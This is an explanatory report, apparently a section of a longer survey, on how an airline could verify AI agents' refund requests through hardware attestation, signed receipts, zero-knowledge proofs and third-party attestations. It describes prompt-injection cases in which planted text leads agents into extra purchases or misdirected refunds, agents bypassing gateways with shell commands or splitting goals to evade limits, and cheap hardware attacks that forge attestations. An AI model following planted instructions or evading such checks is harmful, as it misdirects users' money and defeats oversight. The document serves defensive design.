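The Proof-of-Guardrail experiment covered responses to users. It did not test whether the same method could give a service evidence about the requests it receives, so that use is an inference. It looks technically possible, because the wrapper already handles the agent's tool calls and could hash an outgoing request instead of a response. But the airline would have to supply a nonce, recognise the wrapper's measurement and decide that the guardrail was relevant to refunds.

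Birkholz and colleagues do describe a use of attestation by the receiving side, in which equipment in a power grid or chemical plant could accept commands only from devices that prove they are uncompromised and acting within policy. This is very close to what the airline wants. But a plant's operator can decide in advance which devices may control its equipment, whereas an airline's website has to handle requests from software anywhere.

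Omega, a system presented in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to checking an agent's individual actions. It is designed to run several agents inside one protected virtual machine, with a policy engine outside the agents' reach. Whenever an agent tries to call a tool or contact another agent, the engine checks the message against a written policy and blocks it if it violates that policy.

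The policies can be specific. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent reads planted text stating that guitars must always be bought in pairs, and a policy that allows only one purchase stops the second order. In another, the planted text is an instruction to add $1,000 to any transfer, and the policy requires the user's permission before money moves. A similar rule could catch a refund to an unfamiliar card if the user checked the card number before agreeing.

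When the task is finished, Omega produces a signed report that ties together the agent, the model, the policies, the user's input, the result and a nonce. Measured from scratch, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, while the input and output added about 0.2. Omega can store many of these measurements, so a later request might add little more than the 0.2 seconds for its input and output.

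The researchers used an automated proof tool to show that a valid report can only come from a genuine Omega system, assuming the hardware works as intended. But their prototype lacked the hardware privilege levels that are supposed to isolate the policy engine from agents. They estimated that this protection would add almost no delay, but haven't shown it working in the complete system.

Omega also sends its report to the user who set the task, and only after the task is done. An airline would need the evidence before it paid the refund. Outside services are not part of the system that Omega attests. They receive the agent's request after the policy engine approves it, but the published design doesn't send them proof of that approval.

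### Measuring the model and the rest of the agent

Attestation could also help with a weakness of Know Your Agent certificates, which is that an operator can replace the tested model overnight. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a TEE runs a safety benchmark and signs a record linking the score to a hash of the model. When a user later sends a prompt, another TEE checks that it has loaded the same model and stops if the hashes differ. If they match, it signs a record linking the model, score, prompt and response.

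An airline could use a record like this to confirm that the model behind a request was the one that earned a given score. The score wouldn't show whether the model had handled a particular refund correctly, but the record would at least prevent the operator from testing one model and running a less careful one.

Their prototype was slow because Nitro Enclaves couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. Running a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. A 200-token answer would take nearly two minutes instead of one second. The price per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 instead of $0.12. Compression also lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test to 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU.

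Newer hardware removes much of this penalty. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU that can both attest to their configuration. The system can produce evidence about how a developer fine-tuned or evaluated a model, and about individual chat sessions, with less than 11% overhead for common operations. The stated aim was low overhead compared with other protected computing on the same machine, so this figure isn't necessarily the full overhead of moving from ordinary hardware.

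*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, checks the model, the code of approved tools and a hash of the agent's standing instructions before the agent runs. An airline might want all three measured, since a change to any of them could change how the agent handles refunds. So far the design exists only in simulation, where ordinary software makes the comparisons and no hardware signs a report. It also checks only the first agent that a request reaches, not any other agent to which the first passes the work.

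*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of protected computing for agents, finds the same difficulty more widely. Protecting the model doesn't automatically protect the agent's memory or its connections to tools, and evidence about a chain of agents remains an open problem. The survey concludes that parts of the hardware are ready for limited uses, but no widely established system yet combines them to protect an agent from end to end.

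The hardware is becoming common. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the market researcher IDC in which 18% of organisations used protected computing in production and another 57% were testing it. Most of these organisations were probably protecting their own data, and the figures don't show how many would send attestations to an outside service.

Operators may also be unwilling to publish the checks they run, since a public fraud rule is easier to evade. Imamura proposes a way to attest to private code. One TEE compiles the source code and signs a record linking the source to the compiled program. Another runs automated tests on the same source code and signs the results. The airline could then confirm that the program on the operator's machine came from code that had passed certain tests, without seeing the code. Imamura's prototype runs a tool that looks for common security flaws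 in Python programs.

Such tests could find a known type of flaw, but they might not reveal whether the program enforced the ten-minute rule. A developer could also run many tests and show the airline only the ones that went well. Imamura therefore recommends that the party relying on the results specify in advance which tests it requires. For refunds, the airline would first have to write down the rule it wanted the operator's software to enforce, in enough detail for a machine to test it.

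## Signed receipts, zero-knowledge proofs and independent attestations

An operator doesn't need special hardware to send evidence of a policy check. It can sign a record of the result, prove mathematically that the request satisfies a rule, or collect signed facts from other organisations for the airline to judge. The airline then relies less on a chip manufacturer but has to trust somebody else.

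### A signed record of a decision

The simplest method is a decision receipt, a signed record that a policy engine allowed or denied a particular action. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, sets out a format for these receipts called Acta. A receipt for the airline refund could contain these fields:

| Field | Example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
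| `type` | `protectmcp:decision` | The kind of receipt |
| `tool_name` | `request_refund` | The tool the agent wanted to use |
| `decision` | `allow` | The result, which could also be "deny", "rate limit" or "require approval" |
| `policy_digest` | A hash | The exact version of the rules |
| `payload_digest` | A hash and a size | The contents of the request, without showing them |
| `issued_at` | 2:32 p.m. | When the engine issued the receipt |
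| `issuer_id` | A short identifier | Whose key signed it |
| `signature` | An algorithm, a key identifier and a string of characters | The signature over all the fields above |

Anyone who has obtained the issuer's public key independently can check the signature without contacting the operator.

The format lets an operator leave out much of what the airline needs. Both hashes are optional, and Farley forbids including the request's raw contents, to protect private data. Without the payload hash, a valid receipt might show only that the engine allowed a refund request at 2:32 p.m., with no link to the new card. The airline would have to insist on that hash. It should also ask for a nonce, which the format doesn't include by default, because Farley suggests a 24-hour age limit for receipts sent with live requests, which leaves plenty of time to reuse one.

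The policy hash is more useful if the operator publishes its rules. Farley specifies exactly how to compute the hash from the policy files, so the airline can confirm it has the right version and then check whether the rules mention new cards.

But an operator that holds the key can sign "allow" without running the engine. Farley writes that the signature proves only that the signer asserted the receipt's supporting evidence. The receipt is most useful after something goes wrong, because the operator can't easily deny having signed it.

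Receipts can also form a chain, in which each one contains a hash of the one before. If an operator deletes a receipt from the middle, the hash in the next one won't match, but if it deletes the most recent receipts, the rest still pass. Farley notes that the latest receipt is usually the one an operator would most want to hide. To catch deletions at the end of the chain, someone outside the operator's control has to hold a signed count of the receipts. An "allow" receipt is evidence only that the engine permitted the action, not that the action took place.

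### A gateway outside the agent

If the agent and the policy engine run in the same process, planted text that takes over the agent might also let an attacker tamper with the engine. Michalak (2026), in *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, proposes putting the check in a separate program called a Border Gateway, which the agent can't alter. The name comes from internet routing, where networks check signed records of who may announce a route before accepting it.

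When a session starts, the operator's policy engine issues a signed "envelope" that lists what the agent may do. The agent presents this envelope with each request. The gateway checks that the envelope is genuine, unexpired and based on the current policy, and that it lists the requested action. If the agent has passed the work to another agent, the second agent's permissions can't be wider than the first's. The gateway then signs a receipt and stores it before forwarding the request. Michalak's format, unlike Farley's, always includes a hash of the request's inputs, so it covers the card number.

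The gateway holds the signing key, so a hijacked agent can't issue its own receipts. It also can't request a refund if its envelope covers only flight searches. But the gateway's published procedure has no step that checks which card the money goes to or when the customer confirmed it, so if the envelope allows refunds, the planted-card refund would get a valid "permit" receipt.

The operator normally runs both the policy engine and the gateway. Separating them from the agent therefore protects an honest operator from its own agent, but it doesn't protect the airline from a dishonest operator.

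An agent might also bypass the gateway by sending a request with a shell command, if the gateway covers only certain tools. Michalak suggests closing this gap by routing all outgoing traffic through the gateway. The receiving side can also close it by refusing any request without a receipt, a rule Michalak phrases as "no receipt, no action". This rule is the closest either proposal comes to what the airline is considering, though Michalak's examples are mostly high-risk systems within an enterprise, such as the one that starts its payments.

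Farley's and Michalak's proposals are individual IETF drafts, which anyone can post, and the IETF has endorsed neither. Michalak's draft expired in October 2026, while the August revision of Farley's runs until March 2027. Farley lists 11 implementations, but most appear to come from his own projects. An airline might also have to read several formats, because *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) describes "a growing family" of drafts for receipts about agents' actions.

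### Proving a limit without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. This would help the customer who wants to hide a $200 limit from an airline offering a $184 fare. The agent needs to prove that the fare doesn't exceed the limit.

One way to do this starts with a commitment, a number that hides a value but prevents anyone from changing it later. The customer's software picks a large random number r and computes

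C = 200G + rH

where G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. Software can easily add these points or multiply them by whole numbers, but in practice nobody can work backwards from C to the 200. The customer signs C, and the airline subtracts the fare from it:

C − 184G = 16G + rH

The result is a commitment to the $16 difference, but the airline doesn't know the amount. The agent now has to prove only that the hidden difference isn't negative.

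It does this by proving that the difference fits into 32 binary digits. The number 16 is 10000 in binary, with 27 zeros in front. The agent commits to each digit, then proves that each is 0 or 1 and that together they represent the difference. If the fare were $214, the difference would be −14. Arithmetic on the curve wraps around at a very large prime number, so −14 becomes a number more than 70 digits long, which can't fit into 32 binary digits.

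A simpler proof shows how to prove something about a hidden number. Suppose the agent knows a secret number x, and everyone knows g and y = gˣ, in a system where nobody can feasibly compute x from y.

1. The agent picks a random number w and sends a = gʷ.
2. The airline replies with a random challenge, e.
3. The agent sends z = w + ex.
4. The airline checks that gᶻ = a × yᵉ.

The two sides match because gʷ⁺ᵉˣ equals gʷ × (gˣ)ᵉ. The random w hides x, and an agent that didn't know x could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. The agent can avoid the exchange of messages by using a hash as the challenge. If the hash covers the order number and a nonce from the airline, the proof will fail for any other order.

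Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a working system that uses the same kind of arithmetic the other way round, with a public limit and a secret amount. A trading agent can use it to prove that a client's order is within the limit without revealing the order's size. The system uses Bulletproofs, a method that compresses the proofs about all the binary digits into one. A proof covering 32 binary digits takes 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 to check, and is 608 bytes long.

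The proof covers only the number inside the commitment, which may not be the customer's real limit. A hijacked agent could commit to $10,000 and correctly prove that $184 is less. In the flight example, the customer's signature on the commitment C prevents this. In general, whoever holds the true value has to sign the commitment, or the service needs other evidence of where the value came from. Gopalakrishna considers this a more serious limitation than the amount of computation the proofs require.

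Someone other than the agent must also set the rules. Gopalakrishna gives the example of a compromised agent that registers a limit of about 2 billion and then complies with it. In his system, a governance team signs each rule, and the program that checks the proofs verifies that signature every time it reads the rule.

Even a perfect proof reveals that the limit is at least $184. An airline could find the limit by raising its price until the proofs stopped, so the agent would need to restrict how many offers it answered.

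### Turning a policy into an equation

A refund policy usually has several conditions, including some joined by "or". Gabbay shows how to translate such rules into polynomials, which are expressions made by adding and multiplying. A true statement has the value 0, and a false one has a value above 0:

- "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², which is 0 only if the two are equal.
- "A and B" becomes A + B, which is 0 only if both are 0.
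- "A or B" becomes A × B, which is 0 if either is 0.

Suppose the airline allows a refund if the amount equals the fare, and if the money either goes back to the original card or the customer has confirmed the new one. Writing "confirmed" as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule becomes

(amount − fare)² + (card − original card)² × (confirmed − 1)² = 0

For a $640 refund of a $640 fare, the first term is 0. If the card is new, the second factor is positive, but the customer's confirmation makes the third factor 0. The total is then 0, and the request passes. Without a confirmation, the third factor is 1 and the total is positive. A time limit uses a range check, which equals 0 if a number is within the range and 1 otherwise.

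Gabbay proposes attaching a certificate to an action. The certificate lists the policy, the version of the compiler that translated it, the action, the public data, the approved settings for checking the proof, and the proof. The proof shows that some private data make the equation equal 0, and the airline can check this without seeing the private data.

The airline doesn't have to trust the agent's arithmetic, but it must trust whoever wrote the policy and the compiler. If a programmer accidentally wrote "or" as addition, an honest customer with a confirmed new card would fail the check. If they wrote "and" as multiplication, a refund of the wrong amount could pass with a valid certificate. Gabbay acknowledges that a certificate doesn't prove the policy was wisely chosen or the compiler is free of bugs. His paper describes the mathematics and leaves performance measurements to future work.

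### What the proofs cost

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández provide some of the missing measurements with their prototype for agents' requests. It proves that an agent knows the secret behind its public identifier, that the proof belongs to a certain plan, and that the agent's private attributes satisfy a policy. A separate gateway rejects reused nonces. This table compares their figures with Gopalakrishna's and with a proof of a more general program:

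| What the proof covers | Time to produce | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One amount is within a limit (Gopalakrishna) | 6.2 milliseconds | 1.0 milliseconds | 608 bytes |
| An agent's plan satisfies a small fixed policy (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández) | 352 milliseconds | 309 milliseconds | 805 bytes |
| A program correctly updated a blockchain agent's identity | 38.7 seconds on a GPU | Not given | Not given |

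The two researchers' times include starting the software from the command line, so a continuously running service would probably be faster. Even the measured delay of under a second would be acceptable for a refund, but checking thousands of fare searches this way would need a lot of computing power.

The last row comes from *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), whose system proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. Developers therefore don't have to write each rule as equations, but the proof took thousands of times as long as proving a single limit. The task was also quite different from checking a refund, so the figure is only a rough guide to how long proving compliance with a complicated policy might take.

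The prototype's policy is fixed when the developers build the proof system. If the airline changed its ten-minute rule to five minutes, the developers might have to rebuild the system. The public part of the proof also doesn't include a policy identifier, so the airline would need another way to know which rules the proof covers.

The prototype also depends on a one-time setup using secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so the airline has to trust that the people who ran the setup destroyed them. Bulletproofs needs no such setup. Nobody has independently audited the prototype's proof code.

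### Rules that have no equation

Amounts, dates, lists of approved merchants and yes-or-no facts all translate well into equations, but the question of whether a refund is fair doesn't. An airline could substitute a fixed rule, such as a full refund for any passenger who has a doctor's letter and cancels at least 24 hours before departure. A proof could then show that a request meets the rule's conditions, but someone would still have to decide whether the rule is fair. A passenger who broke a leg three hours before the flight might deserve a refund but not qualify for one.

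An AI model could judge fairness case by case, and researchers have built zero-knowledge proofs that a particular model produced a particular output. Such a proof would prevent an operator from faking the model's judgment, but the judgment could still be wrong.

The airline might prefer a human judgment. Suppose a doctor reads a passenger's medical records and decides that the passenger couldn't have flown. The passenger wants to prove this without giving the airline the records. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that when a check depends on an outside judgment or measurement, as this one does, no method can keep the private data secret in every case, even if the checking party does a great deal of extra work.

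Roughly, a dishonest agent can run the proof software with answers it invented and attributed to the doctor. The airline can detect this only by asking the doctor the same questions, but those questions contain the medical records the passenger wanted to hide.

Chiesa and colleagues also show that the problem can be avoided if the doctor signs each answer together with the question. The agent can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds a genuine signed answer, without showing the airline the records. This works for any such check under standard cryptographic assumptions. The airline has to trust the doctor to sign only honest answers and to keep the signing key safe.

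### Signed facts from separate authorities

A signed judgment can also be useful without a zero-knowledge proof, if the facts aren't secret from the airline. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) builds a whole system from such statements, based on how institutions such as medicine work. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid licence, a patient record and a check for dangerous interactions. Separate authorities vouch for each of these, so nobody has to inspect the doctor's reasoning.

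In his model, the agent plans its work freely but can't carry out certain high-risk actions itself. For those, it has to submit signed facts to what he calls a governance hub, which applies a fixed policy and refuses by default. This resembles the checkpoint in Singapore's SAFR framework, except that the facts must come from independent parties.

His main example is an agent that has written a new software feature and wants to release it to the public. The agent first declares what it wants to do. The hub gives it a random identifier, int-7f3a, and a list of the evidence it needs, which comes from an automated testing service, a code-review service and a security scanner. The agent collects a signed statement from each and brings them to the hub, which makes these checks:

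1. **Signature.** The hub already has each service's public key. The testing service's statement reports that the tests passed and covered 94.2% of the code. If the agent had changed a failed test to a pass, the signature wouldn't match.
2. **Intent binding.** Every statement must contain int-7f3a. The agent can't reuse a clean security scan from yesterday's release, because that scan has a different identifier.
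3. **Freshness.** The testing service's statement expires at 12:05. If the agent presents it at 12:06, the hub rejects it even if nothing has changed.
4. **Completeness.** All three statements must be there. Excellent test results can't make up for a missing security scan.
5. **Decision.** The hub combines the facts and applies the policy. The tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code, at least two reviewers must have approved it, and there must be no unresolved comments and no critical or high-severity security flaws. With only one approval, the answer is no.

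If the answer is yes, the hub either releases the software itself or gives the agent a signed pass for that one action. It records the decision and the evidence, so an outsider can later repeat the checks.

The services have to agree on what the identifier refers to. The sample statement from the testing service contains no hash of the code. Unless the service receiving the statement looks up which version int-7f3a stands for, the agent could have one version tested and release another. Adding the hash to every statement would be a simple fix.

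Farley's receipts can also carry signed statements from outside authorities. He tells recipients to count a statement as independent only if it has its own valid signature, made with a key that they obtained separately and know the receipt signer doesn't control. But these statements don't refer to a particular decision, so the same statement can appear in many receipts. Salfeld-Nebgen's identifier prevents this reuse, which makes his statements better evidence about a single request.

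### Judging the refund instead of the agent

An airline could run such a gate for refunds to new cards. It already knows the booking and the fare. It could ask for a signed statement from the bank that issued the new card, confirming that the card belongs to the passenger, and the customer's signed user authorisation for the refund. Both would have to include the airline's identifier for that refund.

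The customer whose old card has expired would pass. A thief who wanted the money on their own card would fail, because the bank wouldn't confirm that the card was the passenger's. An honest customer's agent that had been misled by planted text would fail for the same reason. The airline wouldn't need to know which model the agent used, who had certified it, or what it had read. A badly behaved agent could waste the airline's time or withhold the statements, but it couldn't forge them.

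The airline would run the check itself, as Kinexys did in its test with Hyundai Card, instead of relying on the operator's report. This is a major advantage over a decision receipt, but the airline would still have to trust the bank and the system that recorded the customer's confirmation.

Getting those statements could be difficult. An airline with customers at hundreds of banks would need each bank's public key, and the banks would have to agree to answer its requests. The bank would learn that its customer was getting a refund. The rule would also prevent passengers from sending a refund to their partner's card, so the airline would need staff to handle exceptions.

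Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits that would also affect the airline. The gate can verify that the bank signed a statement but not that the statement is true. If a criminal had opened an account in the passenger's name or stolen the bank's signing key, the gate would still let the refund through.

Facts can also change after the check. The bank might confirm the card at 2:00 and set the confirmation to expire at 2:05. If the customer reported the card stolen at 2:03, the airline could still pay the refund at 2:04. A shorter expiry time would reduce the risk, and the airline could ask the bank again just before paying.

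An agent can also divide a harmful goal into steps that each satisfy the rules. If refunds above $1,000 need a manager's approval, an agent could request three refunds of $640 on three bookings and collect $1,920 without approval. The airline could add a rule about the total, but it wouldn't see similar requests to other airlines. The gate also can't verify that the declared action is what the user wanted. A customer who wanted to change a flight might have confirmed a refund because the agent misunderstood the request.

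Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype but no timings. He expects the delay and engineering work to be reasonable for high-stakes actions and excessive for many routine ones. A large refund might justify two outside checks, while a fare search wouldn't.

### Comparing the four methods

An airline could combine these methods. Salfeld-Nebgen's gate can accept a zero-knowledge proof or a hardware attestation when a required fact is the result of a calculation. Gopalakrishna links a zero-knowledge proof to a hardware attestation, so the airline could also check which program read the private value. He has tested this only with a simulated attestation authority. The overhead figures below come from separate prototypes on different machines, and the hardware figures come from the Proof-of-Guardrail experiment.

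| Method | What it proves | Whom the airline must trust | Cost | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A known program processed this message | The hardware manufacturer and whoever approved the program | 98 milliseconds to create a proof and 5 to check it, plus a larger server | Whether the program's rule is good enough and its outside data are true |
| Decision receipt | The key holder signed this decision | The key holder, usually the operator | One signature, with no published timing | Whether the check ran and whether the action followed |
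| Zero-knowledge proof | Hidden values satisfy a formal rule | The source of the values, the authors of the rule and its compiler and, in some systems, the people who ran the setup | 6 to 352 milliseconds to create and 1 to 309 to check | Whether the values are true and the rule is the right one |
| Independent attestations | Separate authorities signed the required facts for this action | Those authorities, and whoever runs the gate if the airline doesn't | A request to each authority, with no published timing | Whether the facts are true and still current, and whether the action serves the user's real goal |

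## Forged proofs and false vouching

Each of these methods leaves the airline trusting somebody, such as an operator, a chip manufacturer or a bank. A fraudulent refund request can therefore carry a valid proof even if nobody has broken the mathematics behind it. This can happen in four ways:

- A thief gains control of a signing key and uses it to make valid proofs.
- An issuer, the party whose signature or listing vouches for an agent or a check, vouches for something untrue.
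- Somebody compromises the hardware behind an attestation and forges its reports.
- The proof is genuine and accurate, but the check could never have detected what was wrong with the request.

Older systems than AI agents provide public examples of all four.

### An intruder at a certificate authority

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs to check that the public key it receives belongs to the bank. A certificate authority vouches for this by signing a certificate that ties the key to the web address. In 2011 browsers accepted certificates signed by the Dutch authority DigiNotar for any website.

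That June an intruder got into DigiNotar's network, and in July used the company's signing systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar noticed the break-in within weeks and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and didn't warn the public. Somebody used that certificate to intercept traffic between Google and its users. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted about 300,000 affected network addresses, nearly all in Iran.

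The fraud was discovered in late August, when an Iranian Gmail user saw a warning in Google's Chrome browser, which had its own list of Google's real keys. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

The intruder only needed to be able to use the key, not copy it. So an operator that keeps its key inside secure hardware still has to control which programs can request a signature.

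The damage also depends on whose key is stolen. A thief with the travel assistant's key could pose only as that assistant. DigiNotar's keys were much more valuable because browsers accepted its certificates for any website. A company that certified thousands of agents would be a similarly attractive target.

### How phone companies vouch for callers

An issuer can also mislead people even if no one has hacked it. The best-documented example is STIR/SHAKEN, the US system in which phone companies sign calls to deter spoofing, where a caller displays a number they have no right to use. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates these companies, describes the system and its problems in its proposed rules, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026).

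The company that puts a call on the network attaches a signed record containing its own name, the caller's number and one of three attestation levels:

| Level | What the signing company asserts |
|---|---|
| A, or "full" | It put the call on the network, knows its customer, and has verified the customer's right to use the number |
| B, or "partial" | It put the call on the network and knows its customer, but hasn't verified the right to the number |
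| C, or "gateway" | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad, or it can't meet the conditions for A or B |

The company that delivers the call checks the signature. It can also pass the level to software that decides whether to block the call or label it as spam.

To sign calls, a phone company needs a token from the system's administrators, which it uses to get a certificate from one of 11 approved certification authorities. The designers expected each company to build a reputation through the calls it signed, so that a careless company's signature would gradually lose its value.

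### Why they sign too generously

The company that chooses the level does so for its own paying customer. Numeracle, a caller-identity company, told the FCC that carriers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". An A makes a call look more trustworthy, but a false A mostly harms whoever answers the phone.

The technical standard also lets each company decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number. Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestations to 3,978 spoofed calls with an AI-generated imitation of then-President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's general promise to use only numbers the customer was entitled to use.

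Some false attestations may be honest mistakes. A business can get its numbers from one phone company and place its calls through another, which has no record of who owns the numbers. The signing company's customer may also be a reseller, several steps removed from the person making the call.

In the same document, the FCC calls vague criteria the "primary cause" of improper attestations and later calls dishonest phone companies the "main driver". Clearer rules about what an A attestation means would help with the first problem, but they wouldn't stop a company that knowingly signs for scammers.

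An airline would face the same incentive problem if it accepted operators' own decision receipts. An operator earns money when its agent completes tasks, so it has a reason to sign "allow" in doubtful cases.

### What an A-level signature is worth

The FCC cites an estimate from Numeracle that 48% of illegal calls carry an A attestation. The American Bankers Association studied 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or B attestation. The conferencing company ZipDX says the originating company had signed about 65% of the calls in tracebacks, which follow suspicious calls to their source.

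Even large carriers sometimes vouch for calls they shouldn't. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which analyses calls for carriers, found that in the first half of 2025 certain top-tier carriers gave an A-level rating to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers. Smaller carriers gave that rating to 57% of theirs. In its 2026 robocall report, TNS describes "decreased assurance" that A-level calls are legitimate.

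The most recent figures come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software, and its data cover calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use its products. It counts robocalls (automated calls, which can be legal), so its figures don't measure the same thing as the FCC's.

| Level | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level |
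|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

An A is still useful evidence, since a C-level call was nearly five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level call. But A-level calls are much more common. At these percentages, 10,000 calls would include about 54 robocalls with an A, 22 with a B and 62 with a C, so about 39% of the robocalls at these three levels had an A. This estimate is rough because TransNexus also reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed, more than the three levels combined.

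The ten companies with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls gave the top level, an A, to 71% of the calls they signed in August. In July they had given it to almost all the calls they signed, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026).

Many calls still arrive unsigned. The signed share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, which TransNexus attributed partly to calls passing through older networks that can't carry signatures. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reported a recovery to 44.4%, and August's 54.8% was the highest the company had seen. A phone company can't simply block every unsigned call while so many of them are legitimate.

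### How the regulator responded

The system's administrators have rarely punished false signing. They told the FCC that the only tokens they had permanently revoked on their own initiative belonged to companies that didn't pay their fees or supply revenue data. They revoked others in response to FCC enforcement. As far as the FCC knows, they have never suspended or removed a certification authority.

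This record is surprising because the worst companies seem fairly easy to identify. Twenty-five carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal or unlawful calls that ZipDX analysed. The FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where phone companies describe how they prevent illegal calls, lists more than 10,000 companies.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed adding the three levels to its rules and specifying what evidence justifies an A. A customer's general promise, like the one Lingo accepted, would no longer be enough. The base fine would be $1,000 for each improperly attested call. The administrators would have to vet companies before issuing tokens, and phone companies would have to block most unsigned calls that reach them directly over modern networks. The FCC did not appear to have adopted these rules by early December.

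Other measures have moved faster. Since February, companies that file false information in the database have faced a base fine of $10,000, according to Lerman Senter's *Enhanced Forfeitures for Robocall Mitigation Database Violations to Take Effect*. In September, the FCC proposed a scorecard of how well each company tackles illegal robocalls, according to Keith's *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance* (2026).

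In November the FCC cut eight companies off from US networks for ignoring robocall traceback requests, which they must answer within 24 hours. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that other companies had two days to stop accepting calls from the eight. Phillips's *Fed up with robocalls?* (2026) reports that the FCC also voted on 19 November to deny several Chinese telecom firms direct access to US phone numbers.

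The eight companies lost access for failing to answer questions, which is much easier to prove than that they knew a particular A was false. An airline could similarly refuse any operator that didn't promptly explain a suspicious request.

### Forged reports from protected hardware

Hardware attestation is meant to avoid relying on an operator's word. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that seriously weaken this protection when the operator has physical access to the machine.

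*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes extracting attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. Anyone with such a key can sign a report that falsely states an approved program is running under full protection. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation for protected AI computing while running the work without protection, and extracted secret keys from a protected AMD machine.

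The same group's earlier attack, WireTap, broke the attestation of Intel's SGX system on an older generation of servers. Researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven developed the third attack, Battering RAM, and used it to extract sensitive data from protected cloud servers. All three are cheap but need physical access. The details in this table also draw on SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and on Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*:

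| Attack | Access needed | Cost of the attack equipment |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | The physical machine and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 |
| WireTap | The physical machine | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Limited access to the server's motherboard | Under €50 |

Earlier research estimated that the equipment for such attacks cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues found that a hobbyist could assemble the equipment for their attack from second-hand parts.

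The manufacturers don't plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) both state that physical attacks are outside the scope of their protection, and AMD's document adds that the company plans no mitigation. Intel has indicated that it can't repair current chips with an update, according to Chuang and colleagues. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is "not realistic as of 2026".

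The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company, since the bank already relies on that company to guard the building. But the airline wants protection from the operator, and an operator that owns its server has physical access to the machine and controls its operating system.

An operator using a cloud machine has much less opportunity to carry out these three attacks. The Proof-of-Guardrail experiment used Nitro Enclaves, which Amazon runs in its own data centres. None of the attacks was demonstrated on Nitro.

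### Evidence of where the machine is

Since these attacks require physical access, researchers now want attestations to show who controls the machine as well as what it is running. Imamura recommends hosting attestation services with a party that has no incentive to cheat, such as a cloud provider.

Sakurai's design lets a verifier check that an attestation came from a processor housed by a particular organisation. The organisation signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the verifier compares the certified identifier with the one in the attestation. An attestation forged with a key from a processor outside the organisation still fails, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that processor.

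The extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can also withdraw its certificate as soon as it sells a machine or suspects a problem, without waiting for the manufacturer. But the design assumes nobody can tamper with machines inside the organisation's buildings.

Intel is working on something similar for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead combines the attestation with evidence from a second security component, which the cloud provider certifies. It argues that the provider can be trusted because it would lose its reputation if caught attacking its own data centre.

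Under all of these designs, the airline relies less on the chip and more on whoever houses it. That is probably an improvement if the host is a large cloud company with no stake in a $640 refund. It doesn't help an honest hobbyist whose agent runs on a home computer, because no independent organisation can vouch for the building.

### Accurate proofs and harmful requests

An attack can succeed even when every signature is genuine and every statement is true. In 2020 attackers got malicious code into updates for Orion, a network-management program made by the US company SolarWinds. SolarWinds signed the updates, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. Checking the signature could confirm that an update came from SolarWinds, but not what its code would do.

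Phone calls have the same limitation. An A is evidence that the caller has the right to a number, but it doesn't cover what they say. The American Bankers Association told the FCC that most illegal calls start inside the United States because the callers typically set up phone companies there. Such a company could accurately sign a scammer's call with an A if it knew the customer and had assigned the number itself.

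The refund caused by planted text is similar. The operator's proof can be accurate, so better protection for the operator's key or chip wouldn't stop the refund. The airline would need a different check, such as the bank's statement about the card.

### Keys that expire sooner

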